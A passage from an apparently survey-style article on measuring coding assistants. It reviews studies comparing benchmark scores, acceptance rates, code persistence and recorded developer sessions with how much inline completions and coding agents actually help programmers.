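Later researchers have tried to design scores that reflect more of what programmers care about. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) describes a score that researchers at JetBrains, which makes code editors, developed for inline completion. They assumed that a programmer reads a suggestion from the top and stops when it goes wrong. The score, called KK, is the number of lines before the first one that doesn't closely match a line in the reference, divided by the total number of lines.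 A ten-line suggestion that goes wrong on its third line scores 0.2, even if the remaining seven lines are perfect.

The researchers labelled suggestions by hand for usefulness and used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each score agreed with the labels. Kappa is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For suggestions of several lines, KK reached 0.61, a language model acting as a judge reached 0.50, and checking for an exact match with the reference reached 0.28. For single lines, KK and the language model tied at 0.57, and exact match was close behind at 0.49. The point where a suggestion starts to go wrong therefore seems to matter mainly in longer suggestions.

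This score can rank two models in the opposite order from a test of whether their code works. On a version of HumanEval that asks for a missing piece of code, 64% of answers from Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, an open model from Alibaba, passed, against 54% for JetBrains' multi-language Mellum model. On JetBrains' benchmark, Qwen's KK score was only 0.19, against 0.69 for Mellum. Pavlichenko and colleagues suggest that larger models tend to keep writing after they should have stopped. But the comparison favours Mellum, because JetBrains prepared Mellum's training examples and the benchmark with the same tool. JetBrains' editors also already cut off suggestions at the end of a block, so users might never see some of the extra lines.

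Researchers can also train a model to predict ratings directly. *MATCH* (2025) did this with developers' grades, from 0 to 4, for short pieces of Python, and its predictions matched the grades better overall than existing scores did. The method requires human grades for training, and the researchers tested it on code from the same collection as the training code. It may do less well on longer code or code from newer models.

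When people request code in a chat, following their instructions also matters. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks for a function that uses a loop. A model may instead return a function that calls itself, which passes every test but isn't what the user wanted. The researchers wrote automatic checks for 30 such instructions, including a maximum line length and a particular documentation style, and added them to two existing benchmarks.

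They then compared 31 models' scores with their ratings on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Its coding section had more than 800,000 votes. A weighted average of test results and instruction-following scores predicted the ratings better than either did alone. Instruction-following alone predicted people's ranking of the models better than test results did on realistic programming tasks, but test results were the better predictor on competition problems, where the only aim is a correct answer.

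Zhong and colleagues chose the weights that gave the highest correlation, and their options included giving either score 100% of the weight. The best mixture therefore could not have done worse than either score alone on the same data, so part of its advantage may be luck. Still, the result fits that of Dibia and colleagues. In both studies, tests captured a large part of what people wanted, and another measure captured some of the rest.

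### Do people work faster with a higher-scoring model?

Ratings are only opinions, so a score could match them perfectly and still be a poor guide to how much a model helps people. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people finish tasks sooner with models that do better on benchmarks. Its 243 participants, 80% of them computer science students, worked on short Python tasks for 35 minutes. A control group had no AI, and the others had either inline completion or a chat assistant. From weakest to strongest, the models were CodeLlama-7b, the larger CodeLlama-34b, GPT-3.5 and, for chat only, GPT-4o.

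People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. The differences from that average were:

| Model | Change in time per task | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower | not reported |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 60 seconds faster | 0.10 |

The weakest model on benchmarks was also the least helpful to people, but the relationship is much less clear among the stronger models. Among chat users, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, and people finished tasks 23% faster with it. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but people were only 8% faster with it. GPT-4o brought no significant improvement over GPT-3.5.

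Mozannar and colleagues suggest that benchmark gains may bring little practical benefit beyond a certain point. The study is too small to settle this, with only about 25 to 39 people in each group. The 95% confidence interval for the 8% gain runs from 11% slower to 25% faster. The GPT-4o group also took part later than the others, so people were not randomly assigned to it. No group completed significantly more tasks than the control group, but with fewer than four tasks per person on average, a modest difference would have been hard to detect.

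Some levelling off would not be surprising. A better model reduces the time people spend correcting code, but they still have to understand the task, explain it to the assistant and read the answer. In this study the assistant saw the task description only if the participant typed it in, so even a perfect model would have left participants with work to do.

AI's effect also varied by type of task. With AI, participants took 26% less time on tasks that involved rearranging data and 17% less on tasks that involved editing existing code, but 11% longer on algorithm problems, which came from HumanEval. These differences are only suggestive, but they raise some doubt about the benchmark, because AI helped people least on the type of problem the benchmark uses.

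Participants worked faster with CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b, but they rated it less helpful (3.3 out of 10 against 4.2) and accepted its suggestions less often. Some complained that its inline suggestions had little to do with their code, and others that its chat replies were slow. The model people rate higher is therefore not always the one that saves them more time, which complicates the search for a score that predicts ratings.

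### Benchmarks and everyday programming

Short experiments can't show what people prefer in their own work. For *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a free VS Code extension that showed two inline completions from different models, one above the other. The user could accept either one or keep typing, and each acceptance counted as a vote for the model that wrote the completion. Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

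The researchers ranked the models by these votes and compared the result with other rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was between −0.15 and 0.10 for three well-known test-based benchmarks, and 0.62 for the coding section of Chatbot Arena, where people also choose between two answers.

The benchmark comparisons show no clear link between test scores and which inline completions people prefer, but they covered only eight to ten models each. With so few, a rank correlation has to reach roughly 0.65 to 0.74 to be statistically significant, so even 0.62 could be due to chance. The ten models were also all strong for their time, so benchmarks could order them poorly and still separate them well from much weaker ones.

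Chi and colleagues think the rankings differ because their users' work differed from benchmark tasks. Their users wrote in 103 programming languages and usually wanted code that fitted into the middle of a file, whereas benchmarks often consist of competition-style problems in one language. Formatting can matter a great deal for this type of completion. Many chat models repeated existing code or formatted their answers incorrectly. When the researchers changed the instructions and automatically removed the repeated parts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a benchmark for filling in missing code rose from 56% to 73% without any change to the model.

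Several of the same researchers also built a benchmark from real work, *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They collected editing requests that people had made in their own editors and wrote tests for them, producing 540 problems. When they published the benchmark in November 2025, only one of 40 models solved more than 60% of the problems. Success rates varied by up to 11% depending on how much context a model received, such as which lines the user had highlighted.

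The most direct comparison for inline completion comes from Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams. For 20 versions of their Copilot model, they had benchmark scores and the results of an experiment that randomly assigned which users got the new version. One benchmark was an adapted HumanEval, in which the model fills a gap in existing code. The teams compared scores on multi-line gaps with how much suggested code users accepted and kept, and found rank correlations between 0.07 and 0.36 when they analysed two generations of the model separately. None of the links they reported between a benchmark and users' behaviour was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

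The benchmarks may still be useful despite these results. Each correlation is based on at most ten experiments. The teams had also used benchmarks to reject weak versions before any user saw them, and the remaining versions were probably quite similar. A score can be good at identifying bad models and still look useless in a comparison of only the models that passed.

Another Microsoft benchmark, which replays recorded editing sessions and adds up points for good suggestions, can favor models that make too many suggestions. Versions with higher totals tended to show users more suggestions, and users dismissed more of them (rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.60 in the two generations). The totals were much less correlated with how many suggestions users accepted (0.25 and 0.05). A model that makes more suggestions has more chances to earn points, but in real use each unwanted suggestion takes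 time to read.

A more promising method used a language model as a judge. The model used a programmer's reaction to an earlier suggestion at the same point in the code to predict whether they would accept the new one. Versions with a higher ratio of predicted acceptances to rejections had fewer dismissals in both generations (−0.71 and −0.45), though this evidence is also weak.

Benchmarks usually test a model alone, not the whole product that programmers use. When Microsoft kept ignored suggestions from reappearing in a different form, dismissals fell by 22% without any change to the model. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports that JetBrains' cloud service also filters its suggestions, showing only a third of the completions that still fit the code by the time they are ready. Programmers may therefore never see many of the answers that a benchmark would count.

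*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied what happened when developers using coding agents lost access to a higher-scoring model. In June 2026, a US export control directive made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had scored 80% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to existing projects, and Opus 4.8 had scored 69%. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

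Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also studied developers who moved to newer Claude models at other times in 2026. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2), and the number of pull requests they merged per week rose by 2.4% relative to developers who had not switched (−4.9% to +10.2%). None of these changes was statistically significant, although the newer models scored 5 to 18 points higher on the benchmark than the older ones where scores for both were available.

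The merge rate had little room to rise because developers were already merging about 95% of their pull requests before the upgrades. They nearly always approved their own work, so a merge shows their own satisfaction, not an independent reviewer's. Hua also did not measure working time. A better model could have saved each developer an hour a day without changing how many pull requests they merged.

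Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. If so, a benchmark of harder problems can show a real difference between two models, but these developers would rarely notice it.

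## Where does the time go when programmers use suggestions?

With inline completion, programmers spend much of their time checking suggestions, some of it after they have accepted the code. With coding agents, they write less code themselves and spend more time giving instructions, watching the agent and testing what it produces. Most of the evidence comes from studies that recorded people at work, usually 10 to 30 per study. These samples are too small for precise averages, but the recordings show work that benchmarks and usage logs don't capture.

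### Acceleration and exploration

For *Grounded Copilot* (2022), Barke, James and Polikarpova watched 20 programmers, 15 from universities and 5 from industry, use the first version of Copilot. The programmers worked on a chat program, a chart or a text puzzle for 20 to 40 minutes, explaining what they were doing as they went. The researchers looked for patterns in the recordings, designed new tasks to test them, and concluded that people use Copilot in two modes.

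In acceleration mode, the programmer already knows what to write and wants to type it faster. Participants usually reached this mode once they had broken a task into small steps they understood. They mostly accepted suggestions that finished the current line, and judged them at a glance by looking for the function names or structure they expected. If a suggestion didn't match, they kept typing. They fixed errors in a suggestion only when the fix was obvious, such as correcting a slightly wrong function name.

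Long suggestions were a nuisance in this mode. One participant rejected a 16-line suggestion after looking at it for four seconds. Others felt they had to read whatever appeared, and lost their train of thought. Three participants had switched Copilot off before the study, partly because it distracted them.

In exploration, the programmer is looking for a way to start or to get around a problem. Participants described what they wanted in a comment, and many opened a panel of up to ten suggestions. They read the code carefully, ran it or looked up the documentation, and sometimes combined pieces of several suggestions. They were much more willing to take code that needed work. One accepted a 40-line block and said, "It's close enough to what I want that I can modify it."

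The same person could react differently to long suggestions. One participant was writing a single line to test whether a chat message began with a slash when Copilot offered a large block of code. The participant said this was far more than they needed and deleted everything except the first line. At another point, the same participant was writing a function to handle messages, and Copilot suggested 15 lines that divided the messages into cases. The participant kept the cases but deleted the code inside each one.

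The net value of a suggestion also differs between the modes. Suppose a suggestion takes one minute to read and two to adapt. A programmer who could have typed the function in two minutes loses a minute by using it. The same suggestion saves seven minutes for a programmer who would have needed ten to work out an approach.

Suggestions therefore serve as starting points much more in exploration than in acceleration, when the programmer has already started and mainly wants to type less.

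Participants spent 248.6 minutes exploring with Copilot and 104.7 accelerating. These totals don't show that exploration is more common in everyday work, because the researchers deliberately included unfamiliar libraries in two of the four tasks. People who used the programming language professionally spent more time accelerating than the others. One participant who worked out the text puzzle early spent 15.8 minutes accelerating and 3.4 exploring.

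Vaithilingam and colleagues also found that people sometimes struggled to repair code they hadn't written. In one case, Copilot suggested code that opened a file for reading only, although the program had to write to it. The participant couldn't find the error, spent a long time on an unrelated fix and didn't finish the task.

### How much time goes on checking

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) measured how 21 people at a large organisation divided their time. Each person worked on one task with the August 2022 version of Copilot, for 12 minutes on average. Eleven had never used Copilot before.

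The researchers' software cut each screen recording into short segments, with a break wherever Copilot showed a suggestion or the participant accepted or rejected one. As soon as they had finished the task, participants watched the segments and labelled each with one of 12 activities:

| Activities that involve Copilot | Other activities |
|---|---|
| Thinking about or checking a suggestion | Thinking about new code to write |
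| Accepting a suggestion and putting off the check | Writing new code |
| Waiting for a suggestion | Editing their own code |
| Writing a prompt | Testing or debugging |
| Editing the last suggestion | Looking up documentation |
| | Writing documentation |
| | Not thinking about the code |

Checking suggestions took 22.4% of programmers' time on average, more than any other activity. Writing new code was second at 14%. Checking and editing suggestions together took 34.3%, and all the activities that involved Copilot took 51.5%. Waiting for suggestions took only 4.2%. The programmers varied a great deal, and checking took the most time for only six of the 21.

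Nobody did the tasks without Copilot, so these figures don't show whether the fifth of the time spent checking suggestions was wasted. The checking may have replaced as much typing and web searching, or more. Fourteen participants agreed that Copilot helped them stay focused and search less.

The true share of time spent checking suggestions may also be higher than 22.4%, because each segment could have only one label. If someone checked a suggestion and then began typing, the whole segment counted as typing.

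### Checks that come after acceptance

Participants sometimes accepted a suggestion before properly checking it. Some wanted to see the code in the editor's normal colours instead of grey, and others wanted to see what Copilot would suggest next. Participants labelled 61 segments this way, compared with roughly 350 accepted suggestions in total.

Mozannar and colleagues illustrate this with a programmer who is building a statistical model while Copilot suggests the code a little at a time. The first two rows below follow their example, and the last two show what often happened next:

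| What happens | Label | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot suggests a line that calls a function named `cost`, which doesn't exist yet. The programmer accepts it to see what follows. | Putting off the check | Shown, accepted |
| Copilot suggests the `cost` function, which calls another missing function. The programmer accepts again. | Putting off the check | Shown, accepted |
| The programmer reads all the new code together. | Checking | No accept or reject |
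| The programmer corrects a mistake. | Editing the last suggestion | No accept or reject |

A usage log alone would make some accepted suggestions look like quick successes, because it doesn't show the checking programmers do later. Mozannar and colleagues found that when participants put off checking a suggestion, they spent an average of 3.25 seconds on it before accepting it. Including the later checking raised the average to 15.21 seconds. A few long checks pulled this average up, but the median also rose, from about 2 seconds to 6.5.

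Participants also spent time editing suggestions after accepting them. They edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted without a proper check, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. Suggestion length doesn't seem to explain why they put off checking, because it was about the same in both groups.

### Why people accept one suggestion and reject another

Jiang and colleagues analyzed a large set of logs from 113 developers on 12 projects over six months, without observing the developers at work. They compared accepted and rejected suggestions to find out what might predict a developer's decision, so that an assistant could hide suggestions the developer was likely to reject.

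Whether a suggestion was accepted had more to do with the developer's habits than with the suggestion's features. Accepted and rejected suggestions did not differ significantly in length, similarity to the code above them, or the time they took to generate. Accepted suggestions tended to go to developers who had accepted a larger share in the previous week and who saw suggestions less often.

The researchers then trained a small model to predict each decision. Its two most useful inputs were the version of the code editor and the developer's recent acceptance rate. The editor version stood in for the version of the AI model, which the company kept confidential. Developers accepted suggestions more often in older versions of the editor. The company thinks this is because the AI model had fallen behind as programming libraries changed, but other changes over the same months could also have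 contributed.

The predictions were 97.3% accurate, but always predicting rejection would have been about 90% accurate, because the paper's figures imply that developers rejected about 90% of the suggestions in the test data. Without the editor version as an input, the model's accuracy fell to 89.9%. It still learned something useful from the other inputs, since it was right 83% of the time on a test with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions.

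Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether the suggested code was correct or whether it was what the developer wanted, so their results don't show that developers don't care about quality. The logs also didn't record what the developer was doing at the time, which can greatly affect whether they accept a suggestion. In the labelled sessions, participants accepted 34% of suggestions overall, but only 12% of those that appeared while they were thinking about other code to write.

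### How people repair generated code

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, used an eye tracker to see where people looked as they fixed Copilot's mistakes. Their 28 participants, mostly students, had 20 minutes to fix each of three Java programs. The researchers had chosen prompts that led Copilot to make errors, and the programs contained 12 bugs in all, such as giving lions feathers in a program for managing a zoo.

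Participants often looked back and forth between the code and the comments above it, which were the prompts that had produced it. They were probably comparing the request with Copilot's output. They ran the program about three times as often as they used a debugger, a tool that steps through code line by line. When a long passage had many errors, some deleted it and started again. One participant spent a long time working out the details of Copilot's code and regretted not starting again sooner.

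The researchers told half the participants that Copilot had written the code. This group fixed about seven of the 12 bugs (58%), while the other group fixed about five (45%; p = 0.04). The informed group also reported more effort and spent longer looking at the code. Knowing where the code came from may have made them more careful. But each group had only 14 people, and the researchers tested many differences, so the result needs repeating.

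Eleven of the 14 people in the other group didn't realise that an AI had written the code. Unlike the programmer who accepted a suggestion, a colleague who opens the file a month later may not know where the code came from.

Tang and colleagues describe the frequent glances at comments and the complete rewrites as distinctive of AI-generated code. Their experiment can't establish this because no participant repaired code written by a person. People might treat a stranger's buggy code in much the same way.

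### Has the time moved with coding agents?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* gives the clearest comparison because the researchers randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, which included an agent. The researchers labelled 84 hours of screen recordings from 74 tasks, in steps of about ten seconds.

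When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent some of the difference prompting the AI, waiting for it (4% of their time), and reviewing and cleaning up its output (about 9%). The share of time with no activity on the screen also rose somewhat.

The 9% from the later study isn't comparable to the 22.4% from the Copilot study. The Copilot tasks were short exercises, and the assistant offered a suggestion whenever people paused. The later study covered real work on large projects, and developers didn't use AI on 16% of the tasks where it was allowed.

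Two other studies found that people put considerable effort into understanding an agent's work. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), people spent more than 12 minutes on average interpreting what the agent had done and writing new prompts. The researchers suspect that most of this time went on understanding, but they couldn't measure it separately. In *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025), programmers who use software that reads the screen aloud spent an average of 11.7 minutes reviewing the assistant's responses and 7.5 minutes on prompts. Reviewing code by ear may take longer than reading it, so the balance could be different for other programmers.

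Agents can now work for several minutes at a time. In the real sessions that *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed, agents worked for an average of 6.3 minutes when asked to write code and 3.5 minutes when asked to explain or test it. The time varies widely with the task. Participants in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) usually gave agents small jobs of a minute or less when working on large commercial software, but one let an agent run for 20 to 25 minutes on a prototype.

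Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, recorded what ten experienced developers did during runs of a coding agent. In March 2026, the developers had up to two and a quarter hours to add features to a golf application they had never seen, using Copilot's agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers counted how many of 136 tests each person's code passed and graded how well the person could explain the work afterwards.

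The researchers sorted the developers into four groups by these two results. Depending on the group, developers spent an average of 11% to 38% of their time watching the agent, about 11% to 18% writing prompts, and only 0.7% to 7.7% reading the project's source code. The last figure excludes time spent reading the agent's replies and reviewing its changes.

The four developers who did well on both measures passed 104.5 tests on average and spent about a quarter of their time watching the agent. They rarely opened the code, but they tried out the running application more than the other groups. The four who did poorly on both measures passed 43.5 tests on average and spent 11% of their time watching the agent.

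The remaining two developers show that people can spend time watching and still make little progress, or produce working code they don't understand. One watched for 38% of the session and explained the work well, but passed only 31 tests. The other passed 112 tests but couldn't explain the solution, and said, "I didn't really look at any files." This developer left much of the checking to the agent, using 30% of prompts to ask it to verify its own work.

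Ten people are too few to show which habits work best, and a screen recording can't show whether someone is paying attention. But larger studies have found similar behaviour. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reports that Tang and others analysed 11,579 Cursor and Copilot sessions and found that developers refine their requests as they go and hand the agent some of the work of understanding and checking code.

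Many developers still supervise agents closely. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reason for stepping in, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Stepping in early can save time because a bad approach is usually easier to correct before the agent builds more code on it.

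Time spent waiting for an agent is entirely lost only if the programmer can't use it for something else. Someone who reviews a colleague's code during a six-minute run, for example, may lose very little time. Runs of under a minute are probably too short for this, since the programmer would barely have started another task before having to return.

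## What does the acceptance rate measure?

The acceptance rate measures how often programmers accept the suggestions an assistant shows them. It is slightly higher among programmers who feel more productive, but it doesn't measure whether they keep the code or save time. A company can raise it without making the assistant more helpful, by showing fewer or shorter suggestions. GitHub and Cursor now combine it with other measures, such as how much accepted code stays in the file.

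### GitHub's survey of Copilot users

Much of the case for the acceptance rate rests on a study by GitHub's own staff. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) looked for usage data that would reflect programmers' sense of their own productivity. They emailed a survey to 17,420 people using a free preview of Copilot in their everyday work, and matched 2,047 answers to four weeks of usage records. Copilot then ran on Codex, so the figures describe a much weaker assistant than today's.

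The survey had 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", each with five possible answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The researchers averaged each person's answers into one score for perceived productivity, which is how productive programmers say they are rather than their measured time or output.

The usage records also covered persistence, which is whether an accepted completion is still in the file, unchanged or nearly so, after a set number of seconds. These are the averages per user:

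| Event | Average per user |
|---|---|
| Points at which Copilot could have offered something | 13,085 |
| Completions shown | 1,872 |
| Completions accepted | 504 |
| Unchanged after ten minutes | 241 |
| Unchanged, or changed by less than a third, after ten minutes | 382 |

Users accepted about 27% of the completions they saw. Of the 504 they accepted, 241 (48%) were unchanged after ten minutes. Users had lightly edited 141 (28%) and heavily changed or removed the other 122 (24%).

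More than half of those 122 were deleted or heavily changed within 30 seconds. This fits the habit of accepting a suggestion first and checking it afterwards, which was also seen in the recorded Copilot sessions.

Ziegler and colleagues then compared each measure with perceived productivity:

| Measure | Correlation with perceived productivity |
|---|---|
| Share of shown completions accepted (the acceptance rate) | 0.24 |
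| Share of shown completions accepted and at most lightly edited after ten minutes | 0.22 |
| Accepted completions per hour | 0.21 |
| Share of shown completions accepted and unchanged after ten minutes | 0.17 |
| Accepted characters per hour | 0.16 |
| Share of accepted completions at most lightly edited after ten minutes | 0.04 |
| Share of accepted completions unchanged after ten minutes | 0.00 |

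Of the measures in the study, the acceptance rate accounts for the most variation in how productive people felt, but only about 6% of it. The next two measures account for almost as much, so the study gives little reason to prefer the acceptance rate to a count of suggestions that people accepted and mostly kept.

The bottom row surprised the researchers. They had expected people to feel less productive if they often had to correct or delete code they had accepted, but found no such link.

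### Why keeping the code made no difference

Ziegler and colleagues' explanation is that coding is more than typing, so a "useful template to tinker with" may help as much as a perfect but obvious line, or even more. A programmer might change half of a 20-line function and still find its structure useful, while a correct `return total` saves only a few keystrokes. On this view, many edited suggestions were good starting points, and counting them as failures hid their value.

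If that were the whole explanation, the correlation should have recovered when lightly edited code was counted as a success. It rose only from 0.00 to 0.04, which was not statistically significant. The explanation could still be right for suggestions that people changed by more than a third, since both measures treat those as failures.

Programmers also change code for reasons unrelated to its quality. They may rename a variable or decide that the program should do something else. Ziegler and colleagues note that accepted code eventually becomes just part of the file, so later changes reveal little about Copilot. Conversely, a bad suggestion is still counted as "unchanged" if the programmer switches to another file before discovering the problem.

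The study also compared programmers with each other, which can hide a link between kept code and benefit that holds for each programmer. One programmer might use Copilot for unfamiliar work, keep a third of what they accept and save hours. Another might use it for routine lines, keep nearly everything and save a few minutes. Both may benefit more from the suggestions they keep than from those they delete, yet the one who keeps less will report the greater benefit. Kept code could therefore be more valuable than deleted code even if the correlation across users is zero.

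Developers' attitudes toward Copilot may explain some of the 0.24 correlation. Someone who likes Copilot may accept its suggestions more readily and also give it better answers in a survey. Jiang and colleagues found in their logs that a developer's recent acceptance rate predicted the next decision much better than the length of the suggestion did. Ziegler and colleagues say that they found a correlation, not a cause. They point out that a programmer with a faulty Tab key might accept 80% of suggestions by accident and be no more productive.

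The respondents may not have been typical either. Only about 12% of the people who received the email ended up in the matched data, and this group accepted slightly more suggestions than Copilot users in general. The survey also asked only how productive people felt, which can differ from how fast they work.

### Rates from different tools and settings

The acceptance rate depends heavily on who is programming and when the suggestions appear, so a rate of 27% is neither good nor bad in itself. Ziegler and colleagues found higher rates in JavaScript and Python than in TypeScript. Among users in the United States, the rate averaged 21.2% during working hours and 23.5% at weekends. The hour itself hardly mattered, but people accepted fewer suggestions when they coded outside their usual times. A company that compares two teams by acceptance rate may therefore be comparing their programming languages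 and habits.

The acceptance rate depends even more on how a tool decides when to offer code. In *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024) tested a research tool that could offer to finish the line wherever the cursor was. Its 34 users accepted about 1.4% of the completions when the tool did almost no filtering. Users of an assistant that offered code only after a written request accepted 66%.

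That assistant was Ansible Lightspeed, made by Red Hat and IBM. Ansible is a language for automating computer administration, such as installing the same program on many servers. The user describes a task in one line and presses Enter, and Lightspeed suggests about six lines of code to carry it out. People who have just asked for code are more likely to accept it than people in the middle of typing. Lightspeed also had a narrower job than a general coding assistant, so its higher rate doesn't show that it was a better assistant.

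### Accepted code that people delete

Lightspeed's records show how much an acceptance rate can overstate the use people make of suggestions. Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, studied 3,910 people who had used it on more than one day between April 2023 and May 2024. They received 62,099 suggestions and accepted 40,938, or 65.9%. The researchers then compared each accepted suggestion with the code that the user ended up with:

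| What users did after accepting | Suggestions | Share of accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Left the code as it was | 24,811 | 60.6% |
| Changed less than half of it | 5,672 | 13.9% |
| Changed less than half, but replaced the module | 306 | 0.7% |
| Changed half or more | 2,713 | 6.6% |
| Deleted it | 7,436 | 18.2% |

A module is the named action that an Ansible task performs, and the settings below it depend on the module. Sahoo and colleagues therefore treated a suggestion with the wrong module as a rejection in a stricter count, the strong acceptance rate. This rate includes only the first two rows of the table, which make up 30,483 of the 62,099 suggestions, or 49.1%.

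The records don't show why people deleted so much. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that some users found the grey preview hard to read, so they accepted the code to examine it and then deleted it. Others may have been trying different descriptions of the same task and discarding the results.

The strict count also has errors. Sahoo and colleagues examined 1,710 accepted suggestions in which the user had edited the module. In 346 of them, the user had only shortened the module's name, for example from `ansible.builtin.debug` to `debug`, which refers to the same module. These suggestions were correct but were counted as rejections. In at least 211 others, users had reorganised the code around the suggestion, which was incomplete but probably prompted the new structure. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that people must have seen something useful in a suggestion to accept it and then spend time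 editing it.

People sometimes accept a suggestion knowing that they will delete most of it. *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), a study of Amazon's coding assistant, describes participants who accepted text they didn't need because it resembled what they meant to write. One accepted a sentence and deleted more than half of it, leaving "Write a program tha". This would be a success under the first count and a failure under the strict one, although the participant saved at most about 20 keystrokes.

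### Rejected suggestions that help

A rejected suggestion may still jog the programmer's memory. De Moor and colleagues give the example of a suggestion that has the wrong arguments but shows the right function, whose name the programmer had half forgotten.

Programmers may also reject a suggestion when they did want help. In the data that de Moor and colleagues used to test their filters, users rejected about half of the completions they had requested with a keyboard shortcut. The timing must have been right because they had asked for help, so the problem was probably the code. When users reject a completion they didn't request, the code may be good but the timing wrong. The acceptance rate counts both kinds of rejection in the same way.

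De Moor and colleagues used acceptance to measure the timing of suggestions. To measure quality, they scored how similar in meaning the accepted code was to what was in the file 30 seconds later. With one simple filter, the acceptance rate fell by more than half, but the accepted code had the highest similarity score of any version (0.94, against 0.76 without a filter). Users accepted only about 60 of the completions that filter let through, so the exact difference is uncertain.

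### Raising the rate without helping

Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2022 that a company could raise the acceptance rate by cutting each suggestion in two. Suppose an assistant shows 100 suggestions and the programmer accepts 30. The company then splits each suggestion and shows the second half only after the programmer accepts the first. The programmer accepts both halves of the same 30 suggestions, which makes 60 acceptances out of 130 suggestions shown. The rate rises from 30% to 46%, but the programmer gets the same code and presses Tab twice as often.

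Hiding suggestions that people would probably reject has a similar effect on the rate. It may help programmers by giving them less to read, but it doesn't improve the suggested code. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* reports trials in which JetBrains added such a filter to its editors. The acceptance rate rose by 47% for Java, 33% for Python and 48% for Kotlin, relative to the rate without the filter. The share of all typed characters that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%. This fall was not statistically significant, with only 157 to 278 users per language, so it is unclear whether the filter hid code that people wanted.

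A large rise in the acceptance rate can also come from something other than the filter. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter that used signs such as typing speed and pauses to decide whether to request a suggestion, without looking at the code. The paper reports that the filter cut requests by about 35% and raised the acceptance rate from 18.4% to 34.2%.

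The filter can't account for all of that increase. Programmers originally accepted about 18.4 of every 100 suggestions. Even if the filter removed 35 suggestions that they would all have rejected, the rate would rise only to 18.4 ÷ 65, or 28%. Al Awad and colleagues compared one period with a later one, and only nine developers used the tool regularly, so changes in their work or habits may have produced the rest.

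### When an assistant should show a suggestion

Instead of maximising acceptance, an assistant could show a suggestion whenever it expects to save the programmer time. This is the idea behind Mozannar and colleagues' break-even rule in *When to Show a Suggestion?*

The rule counts waiting and reading as a cost every time, and a saving only when the programmer accepts:

expected saving = chance of acceptance × (writing time − editing time) − (waiting time + reading time)

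The assistant should show the suggestion if the result is above zero. Consider two suggestions that the assistant could show at the same point:

| | One line | Whole function |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance | 60% | 25% |
| Waiting and reading | 2 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Writing by hand | 12 seconds | 600 seconds |
| Editing after acceptance | 0 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Chance needed to break even | 2 ÷ 12 = 17% | 60 ÷ 420 = 14% |
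| Expected saving | 0.6 × 12 − 2 = 5.2 seconds | 0.25 × 420 − 60 = 45 seconds |

Both suggestions are worth showing, but the function saves almost nine times as much on average, even though the programmer rejects it three times out of four. An assistant rewarded for acceptance will choose the line. Mozannar and colleagues found that using acceptance as a reward can lower the quality of suggestions, and de Moor and colleagues describe the suggestions this reward favours as shorter and typically less useful.

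Predicted acceptance is safer as a way to hide suggestions that programmers will almost certainly reject. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on past records of 535 programmers and about 168,000 suggestions, but no programmer worked with the filter. Their method first uses the programmer's recent activity to determine whether to generate a suggestion. If it generates one, a second model checks the suggested code to determine whether to show it. The method would have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, 95% of which the programmers had rejected. It would have avoided generating about half of the hidden suggestions. The acceptance rate would have risen by about 7 percentage points.

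The formula assumes that a rejected suggestion doesn't change how long the programmer then takes to write the code. If the rejected function gives the programmer an idea that cuts the writing time from 600 to 480 seconds, the expected saving rises from 45 to 135 seconds. Two-thirds of that saving then comes from rejected suggestions, which the log records as failures. A bad idea can also increase the writing time, as it did for the Copilot user who spent the rest of the session on a regular expression.

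### What GitHub and Cursor measure now

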